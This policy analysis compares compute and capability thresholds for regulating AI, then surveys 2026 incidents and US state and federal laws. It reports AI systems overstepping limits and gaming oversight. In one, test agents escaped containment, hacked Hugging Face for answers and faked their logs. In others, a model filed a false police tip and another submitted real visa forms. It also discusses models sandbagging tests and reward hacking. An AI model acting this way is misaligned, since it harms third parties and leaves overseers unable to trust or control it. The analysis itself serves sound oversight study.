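A general scale can miss narrow biological models. Some models read and write only DNA or protein sequences, so they can't answer a question in English. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if the model has at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent. A sequence model would therefore get no score, and no general test would show whether it could help somebody design a more harmful toxin or virus. Biden's executive order set a separate compute threshold for such models, a thousandth of the general one. A capability threshold would need separate tests for them too, and ideally tests of what a person could do with a sequence model and a chatbot together.

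Even among general models, a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous in every way. Anthropic uses automated tests to score its models for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that departs from what people intended. IT之家 reports that the scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If the scores are accurate, the most capable model in the series is the least likely to misbehave on its own initiative, although it could do more for a criminal who got past its safeguards. Kaplan warns, however, that larger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

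### Models close to the cut-off

Suppose that a law places a model in the upper tier if it answers at least half the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge. A particular model would answer 48 per cent of all such questions correctly, so it belongs in the lower tier. The regulator gives it 200 questions chosen at random. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, is

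√(0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The cut-off is only 2 points above the true rate, which is 0.57 standard errors. On a normal curve, about 29 per cent of results lie beyond that, so the model would pass and enter the upper tier about 29 per cent of the time. (The exact figure is 31 per cent if a score of precisely half counts as a pass and 26 per cent if it doesn't.)

The reverse error is more worrying. A model with a true rate of 52 per cent has the same 29 per cent chance of scoring too low and escaping the extra duties. If its developer could run the test three times with fresh questions and report only the lowest score, the chance would rise to about 64 per cent. The regulator would need about 1,700 questions to reduce the chance to 5 per cent for a single run.

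Longer tests are feasible for factual knowledge but not for the most realistic assessments, such as threat simulations, which nobody can repeat 1,700 times. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulation in which novices work through the central steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and assessors compare the groups' success rates.

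A regulator can instead allow for error by lowering the cut-off. If a true rate of 50 per cent is the level that matters, a cut-off of 44 per cent on the 200-question test would miss a model at that level less than 5 per cent of the time. But it would also put the harmless model with a true rate of 48 per cent in the upper tier about 87 per cent of the time. This is probably acceptable if the extra duty is only more testing.

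A benchmark score also depends on more than the model, and adding questions would not remove this source of error. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a result as the product of the model, its settings, the surrounding software and the scoring method. The settings include how long the model may reason before it answers. The software determines whether the model can search the internet or run code, and how clearly the prompt explains the task. According to the guide, small changes to these would probably reorder the top five models on most benchmarks.

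If better tools were worth five points on Epoch AI's index, a model at 145 would go from an expected 48 per cent on ARC-AGI to 72 per cent, with no change to its parameters. A regulator can require standard test conditions to make comparisons fair, but an attacker will use whatever works best. Tools also keep improving after a model's release. If a hosted model's effective ability rises above a threshold, its developer can withdraw or restrict it, but a developer cannot do this with a model that people have already downloaded.

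Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. For example, a model that recognises a test of weapons knowledge might deliberately do badly on it.

Recognising a test does not always distort results in the expected direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. But models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. The study measured behaviour rather than ability, but if the same holds for ability, tests could rank models correctly while giving the wrong level for each. That would be good enough for a law that covers the ten most capable models, but not for one with a fixed cut-off.

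Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, separated models well when GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent. By 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent, and Understanding AI puts the practical maximum at about 93 per cent because roughly 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Once leading models reach the top of a test, their scores show that they have at least a certain ability, but not how far they exceed it.

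### The thresholds in developers' frameworks

The leading developers already set their own capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which specify in advance the model abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. These thresholds concern particular dangers, so they avoid the main weakness of a general scale.

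In 2025 several AI companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. This has the same effect as lowering the cut-off in the 200-question example, because the companies treat models whose tier is uncertain as part of the upper tier.

That approach gets harder as models pass the existing tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, notes that companies justify releasing models partly by using tests the models fail to show that the risk cannot exceed some level. If a model passes every test, the company has to devise harder ones, add safeguards or hold the model back. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in 2025 that evaluations were not on track for the role that capability-based rules would give them.

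State laws require a framework only from large frontier developers. A small developer may have no framework and may never look for the abilities that would put its model above another developer's capability threshold. Capability thresholds therefore sort models already covered by a compute threshold but do little to find capable models below it.

### Leaving the definition to officials

A June 2026 US executive order leaves officials to define which models it covers rather than setting a boundary itself. It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

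The same month, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, reportedly because of its cyberattack capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the officials' action but observed that they had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release.

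Discretion is useful where capability is uneven, because officials can respond to a worrying result in one field without waiting for a model to exceed a general score. In principle, they could also pick out a small model as readily as a large one. The European Commission's power to designate models serves a similar purpose, but the AI Act publishes the criteria. Without published criteria, a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined and cleared a smaller model or never looked at it.

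Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, with a process for updating it. This would keep some of the flexibility and give developers a written standard.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different kind of boundary, based on perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

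perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) × the sum of log(pᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. *L* is the pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity. OpenAI's figures for *L* range from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for the model that did well at mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. These numbers are low because OpenAI tested the models on its own code, much of which is predictable.

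Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Under its approach, progress beyond the first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor a model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

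One clear advantage of perplexity over training compute is that it stays the same when a better method lets a developer build an equally good predictor with a third of the computation. A limit based on perplexity would therefore cover the more efficient model too. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

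Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies use different test texts and split text into tokens differently, but it is possible if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring loss per byte in future, so that the choice of tokens would matter less.

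Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect predictor could achieve, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If that minimum is 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes only about a sixth. Equal steps on the scale may therefore represent very different gains in ability, so a limit that looks cautious may not be.

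In his December 2026 reply, Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, it is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Third, he worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed practice tasks can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

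Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The lack of an upper bound matters more for uncovered models than for leading ones. A good loss would be a reason to examine a small model closely, but regulators could not safely ignore the model if its loss were poor, because later training might have made it far more capable.

Kaplan would track a model's general ability after all training is complete, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance.

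Scores on Kaplan's preferred measure of general ability are also hard to compare across versions. Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by a third party, too few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones to make the two sets of scores comparable. A law that set a limit at 150 would have to specify whose index applied and who could inspect the questions.

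### Boundaries that are not natural

A threshold can be useful even if capability has no natural breaks. A car going 31 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than one going 30, but a limit of 30 is useful because faster driving is more dangerous and both drivers and police can measure speed. A limit of 28 or 32 would have worked nearly as well, so legislators just need to choose a number in a sensible range and enforce it.

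If danger rises gradually with ability, a model with a true rate of 48 per cent is almost as dangerous as one with 52 per cent, so mistaking one for the other does little harm. A misplaced line between tiers would do far more harm if danger rose sharply at some unknown point, as it might for a skill with a steep slope.

The comparison with speed limits works less well when capabilities are uneven. A speed camera does not detect a drunk driver travelling at 25, which is why countries have separate laws against drink-driving. Similarly, lowering the threshold on a general capability scale from 150 to 145 would not catch a sequence model that could help design a toxin, because its danger is unrelated to its place on that scale. Speed is also a stable measure, whereas a capability score can rise after the official test because somebody has written better tools.

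Because capability is uneven, the regulator should test for particular dangers separately and include some models below the general threshold. It need not test them all. If 5 per cent of uncovered models had a dangerous skill and the test always detected it, testing a random sample of 60 would find at least one such model about 95 per cent of the time.

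## Incidents and harms involving systems outside the top tier

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. The test measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. According to KQED, the models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment but got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

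Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the intrusion, which it detected and stopped itself days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a shared message board, and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

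One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The incident therefore supports the view of threshold defenders that new dangers appear first in the leading models. A compute threshold may also have missed a leading model, depending on why California required no report.

### Two explanations for the missing report

KQED says the incident fell outside the law because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Such an incident must kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, instead says that the compute threshold kept the incident out of scope, and he attributes this explanation to a California review.

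The duty to report incidents applies to those involving a developer's "frontier models", as the law firm ZwillGen notes, so an event is reportable only if it meets the definition of an incident and involves a model above the compute threshold.

There is good evidence that the attack did not meet the definition. Nobody reported a death or injury. The closest fit is a clause on models that deceive their developer, since the agents faked their logs. That clause excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. California's officials evidently disagreed, or thought the attack did not qualify for some other reason. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That could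 refer to severity or to compute, but a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which concerns the kind of incident rather than the size of the model.

Newsom seems to have reached the same conclusion. In September he asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Making those incidents reportable would not have helped if the compute threshold had been the only obstacle.

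The evidence for McCandlish's explanation is thinner. Outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI used to train the models, although Anthropic's disclosure about its own models makes a figure below 10^26 plausible. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that no frontier company had met SB 53's "thresholds" for reporting when the law passed. Mission Local took "thresholds" to mean the level of threat. If she meant compute, she contradicted outside analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), who estimated that a few models already exceeded 10^26, though such estimates can be far off.

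KQED's explanation is better supported, and it is enough by itself to explain why the attack was not reportable. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have changed that while the definition stayed the same. If McCandlish is also right, widening the definition alone would not have been enough either, and legislators would need to change both the threshold and the definition.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so if OpenAI's models were too small for SB 53, they were probably too small for SB 1047 as well.

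### What California now proposes

On November 18, 2026, Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report he had ordered in September, which state agencies wrote with four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the report as a step towards mandatory standards. The report's main recommendation on incidents would remove the obstacle that KQED identified. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and that the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.

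The report also proposes independent testing during training and development and after release, according to the governor's announcement as printed by Random Lengths News. Testing before release matters because OpenAI was testing the models internally when they attacked Hugging Face, and one of them was not yet on the market. Other proposals would let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit how much computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research.

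The proposals would do less for systems outside the top tier. According to Wiblin, the new standards and evaluators would apply to large frontier companies. CalMatters's list of the report's main recommendations does not include a lower compute threshold. If legislators widen the definition but still require reports only on models above 10^26, a company could leave the same behaviour in a smaller model unreported. Legislators could prevent this by requiring covered companies to report incidents involving any of their models.

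They would also have to define loss of control, which is contentious. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of OpenAI's models as "rogue". She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task OpenAI had assigned. A company could try to avoid reporting an incident by arguing similarly that its model had pursued the goal it was given, so nobody had lost control of it. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to decide whether the model had been out of control.

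The recommendations are not yet law. California's legislature returns on December 7, and Wiblin notes that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

### A false tip from a smaller model

Incidents at the leading companies have also involved models well below the most capable. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the company's smallest and cheapest line, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

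*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

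No one died or was injured in either case, so SB 53's definition excludes both, regardless of the model's size. The table compares the current law with two broader rules, assuming that each incident would count as a loss of control.

| Incident | SB 53 as it stands | Any loss of control, but only above 10^26 | Any loss of control, any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not reportable | Depends on the models' training compute | Reportable |
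| False tip to police | Not reportable | Depends on Haiku 4.5's training compute | Reportable |
| Visa applications | Not reportable | Depends on the model's training compute | Reportable |

A practical drawback of the middle column is that outsiders could not tell whether a developer that failed to report was breaking the law or exempt from it.

The Philadelphia case also shows a problem with SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, which starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A two-day deadline would speed up the report by up to 13 days, but it would not shorten the weeks before the developer notices. Hugging Face, too, found the attack against it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

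### Reporting duties for models of any size

Some recent proposals for incident reporting would not depend on training compute. After Anthropic's October disclosures, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer describes no size limit, though the task force was still designing the reporting process. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that tracks such cases, wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. California and Illinois encourage but do not require reports on smaller models.

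A duty to report incidents places little burden on a small developer because it applies only when something goes wrong. Continuous monitoring is more burdensome. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents, such as break-ins. It said its own new security measures had taken a lot of engineering work and delayed research. One expert thought the request might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

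This suggests a reporting duty for every developer and a monitoring duty only for those whose models or resources justify the expense. Developers who don't monitor their models will discover fewer incidents, so a regulator would receive too few reports from small companies. It would still learn about attacks that victims noticed and traced to those companies.

### What incident counts measure

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute supports, collects posts on X about AI systems that seem to deceive or manipulate people or to get around rules. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). By late August it had counted more than 1,600 that year. Most cases did no catastrophic harm, according to the Russian news report *"Потеря контроля"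 над ИИ* (Profile.ru, 2026). In one, a personal AI agent in Australia removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its user.

A count of posts depends on how many people use a system and how likely they are to complain publicly, as well as on how often it misbehaves:

expected reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose people use a leading chatbot 500 million times, with 2 incidents per million uses, and report 10 per cent of the incidents. That produces 1,000 incidents and 100 reports. Suppose they also use a smaller model 50 million times, with 6 incidents per million uses, but report only 2 per cent, which produces 300 incidents and 6 reports. The leading chatbot would appear almost 17 times as often in an incident database, although the smaller model has three times as many incidents per use.

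At least some of July's increase in the count may also reflect publicity rather than worse behaviour. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility the following week. After that, people who saw an AI system do something odd were probably more likely to post about it.

Company disclosures have a similar bias. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta later disclosed an incident too. A small developer that runs few tests and has no monitoring team may not notice when a model escapes, and so would have nothing to disclose.

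Official data will be skewed towards covered models. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for future policy, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, but developers that make only small models don't have to supply any. California's annual summaries of incident reports begin in January 2027 and will be anonymised and aggregated, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the summaries contain hardly any incidents with uncovered models, the most likely explanation will be that nobody had to report them.

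The AI Incident Database lists the developer, the user and the people harmed in each incident, but not the model's training compute, so nobody can sort its entries directly into covered and uncovered models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new entries for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues also found little systematic data on how common or severe most AI harms are, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

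### Harm from small and simple systems

Some of the worst harms in welfare and hiring came from systems that needed almost no computation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, averaged people's yearly income over fortnights and demanded repayment of benefits that many had been entitled to. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no trained model, so its training compute was zero.

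From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that accused claimants of fraud. When the state reviewed 22,427 accusations that the system had made without human involvement, it found that nearly 21,000, or 93 per cent, were wrong. In hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. More than 200 qualified applicants lost their chance of a job, and the company paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023.

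Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to an image of a shoplifter. By January 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight such arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software.

Sexual deepfakes, fake nude or sexual images of real people, come from both small tools and large companies. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Such tools are often adapted from open image generators such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers reported using 150,000 hours of computation on A100 chips to train the first version. If the chips ran at 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, that is between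 5 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, a leading developer, also generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to a January 2026 estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Lawsuits allege similar harms from specialised and general-purpose chatbots. In 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer sued Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate characters and friends, alleging that one had contributed to his suicide. In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, making the same allegation about their son's death and ChatGPT, the best-known general-purpose chatbot. These are allegations, not findings, but the risk seems to depend more on how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person than on whether its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

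These counts are not comparable. A database might record Robodebt, which affected 433,000 people, as a single entry and each wrongful arrest as a separate one. A person rejected by hiring software rarely learns why, and the victim of a deepfake may never see it. Welfare errors seem unusually well documented partly because public agencies keep records that courts can demand.

### Coverage gaps and harms outside the law's purpose

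Few of these cases show a coverage gap in the frontier laws, because the laws were never meant to prevent them. SB 53 covers risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The harm must also result from particular causes, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to more than a billion US dollars, but a government demanding money from its citizens because of faulty calculations is not the kind of disaster the legislators had in mind.

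The November recommendations are also limited in this way. CalMatters points out that they don't deal with automated discrimination, job losses or harm to children. Their coauthors argue that licensing auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to check models for other harms. That may be true where the checks need similar skills, but an expert in testing models for cyberattacks won't necessarily know how to find bias in a hiring program.

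The Hugging Face attack is closer to the law's purpose. No one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, but according to SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), incident reports should help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. An autonomous attack on another company is a warning of such capabilities. The law's narrow definition excluded it, but there was also a coverage gap only if the models were below the compute threshold. The false police tip is weaker evidence, since it revealed poor control over a small model but no capability for catastrophe.

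No public record describes an uncovered model causing harm on the scale these laws address, but this is only mildly reassuring. Even if such a disaster had a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the probability of seeing none in the three years since the first American threshold would be 0.95^3, or about 86 per cent. Testing what uncovered models can do is more informative than waiting for an event that rare.

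Case records also cannot show whether uncovered systems would have received more scrutiny without a threshold. Robodebt, the false fraud accusations in Michigan and Williams's arrest all happened before Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, so no compute threshold can have caused officials to neglect the systems involved. In these cases, governments failed to supervise small systems even though no law singled out large ones.

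Later cases have the opposite problem, because they can't be compared with cases where no threshold existed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, although SB 53 had not required a report. His lawsuit shows that officials can act on an incident that falls outside a frontier law. But OpenAI is one of the most prominent companies in the world, and the attacks had made headlines for months. A small developer with an obscure model might never have caught his attention, with or without SB 53.

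## Where legislators and regulators have directed their attention

In September 2026, a year after he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom signed laws on AI in the workplace, companion chatbots and AI auditors. None of them depends on training compute, so they apply to systems on both sides of SB 53's 10^26 threshold. Their passage suggests that California was still interested in regulating other kinds of AI after SB 53. But the state might have passed more or stronger laws without SB 53, and it is hard to tell from a statute how much work officials will put into applying it.

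### California after SB 53

The No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. According to a review of the legislative session on Mondaq, the state's union federation sponsored the bill, and the business group CalChamber led the opposition, objecting to the bill's broad definitions. Newsom signed it on September 30, the last day he could. Unions and employers would probably have fought over this bill whether or not SB 53 existed.

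SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must find out users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot and, by default, limit children to an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Most of the duties start on July 1, 2027. The National Law Review reports penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations.

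Parts of SB 1119 resemble SB 53, the frontier AI law. Operators must publish a safety policy and set up a way for outsiders to report incidents. They must also hire independent auditors and send audit summaries to the Attorney General. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the same figure SB 53 uses, are exempt from the audit requirements until 2032. Legislators may have learned from writing SB 53, though audits and risk assessments were common in regulation long before it.

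The third subject was the auditors. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with Californian law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from January 2029, stay independent of the company and keep records for at least ten years. SB 813 adds optional state recognition for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. According to another Mondaq briefing, neither law requires a company to have an audit, but a company that has had one can cite it in court if somebody sues over harm from its model. The first child safety audits under SB 1119 are due by January 1, 2029, the day registration becomes compulsory, so the same auditors could check both frontier models and small chatbots.

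Newsom also vetoed three AI and privacy bills that year, mostly because he found them too broad or impractical. He said the state budget did not adequately cover the cost of one, a ban on selling sensitive personal data. That objection comes closest to displacement, since overseeing frontier models also costs money, but nothing in Mondaq's account suggests he was saving the money for that.

### Which officials do the work

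The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. It has no role in workplace discipline or child safety, so reading the reports takes no time away from work on either.

The Attorney General's office enforces SB 53 and is suing OpenAI over the cyberattacks. Under SB 1119, it must also receive audit summaries and, by January 2028, set up a way for the public to report incidents involving companion chatbots. A long case against a leading developer could occupy lawyers who would otherwise pursue chatbot operators. SB 1119 reduces that risk by letting other public prosecutors bring cases and letting harmed children or their parents sue under parts of the law.

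The Government Operations Agency also has work on both frontier models and other kinds of AI, and how well it can do both depends on its staff. Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom issued an executive order that gave the agency about two months to recommend new safeguards for frontier companies, including auditors stationed in their offices and a "kill switch" for their models. That is the agency's earliest deadline, but the order also brought forward some deadlines under the auditor laws by about a year. The agency must now publish its criteria for recognised auditors by May 1, 2027, as part of a system that will serve other kinds of AI.

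Data on staff hours, investigations and hearings for each type of system would show much better than a list of statutes whether thresholds draw scrutiny away from uncovered systems. An agency's total budget would not be enough, because it could grow while the part spent on uncovered systems shrank. It is also too early to judge New York and Illinois by their regulators' work, since companies there have no duties under the frontier laws until 2027.

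### Colorado and Utah

Colorado has no frontier law, yet it weakened its rules on how people use AI. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a law that regulates automated decisions mainly by requiring notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the old law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled.

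Industry and federal pressure are likely causes of this. Colorado had no frontier law that could have caused it. If California ever cuts its rules on hiring software, the same pressures could be responsible, so blaming SB 53 would require further evidence.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia combined frontier safety and child protection in one bill, HB 286. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan, as well as a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate (Broadband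 Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

HB 286 shows two ways a frontier law could leave uncovered systems under-scrutinised. The bill applied a compute threshold to child protection, even though the harm has little to do with compute, so a company with a smaller model could have run a popular companion chatbot for children without writing a child protection plan. The child protection provisions also failed along with the frontier ones when the White House opposed the bill. California avoided both problems by passing separate laws.

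### Federal pre-emption

Displacement would reduce scrutiny of uncovered models by taking up officials' limited time, but a federal threshold law could reduce it more directly. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. If it did this for models of every size while placing federal duties only on the largest, states could not regulate the models that federal law left uncovered.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that "development" included training a model and deciding whether it was safe to release. No state could have required safety tests before the release of an open-weight model trained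 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, one-twentieth of the draft's own threshold for frontier models.

Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how much existing law the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave state frontier laws such as Illinois's in place, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could pre-empt all three state frontier laws. The draft's wording supports DLA Piper's reading, since the state laws regulate how companies assess models before release. Bullock expects a court would probably extend pre-emption beyond those three laws. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* warned that the draft might also override some child safety bills.

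Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, control government purchases and enforce general laws that do not target developers. SB 947 and SB 1119 would therefore almost certainly survive.

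The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size, but its federal duties start only above 10^26 operations. A state rule that made small developers disclose their tests for weapons knowledge might still survive, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as something that only frontier models can cause. But a court could decide the opposite, because the clause on testing refers simply to "an AI model".

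The clause on incident reporting is clearer. It covers safety or security incidents involving any AI model, including those that could not have led to a catastrophe, so California would probably be unable to require reports on incidents involving small models, such as the false tip that Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. The federal duty would cover that incident only if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

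The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take better training methods into account. But if those methods let developers train capable models with less compute than the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

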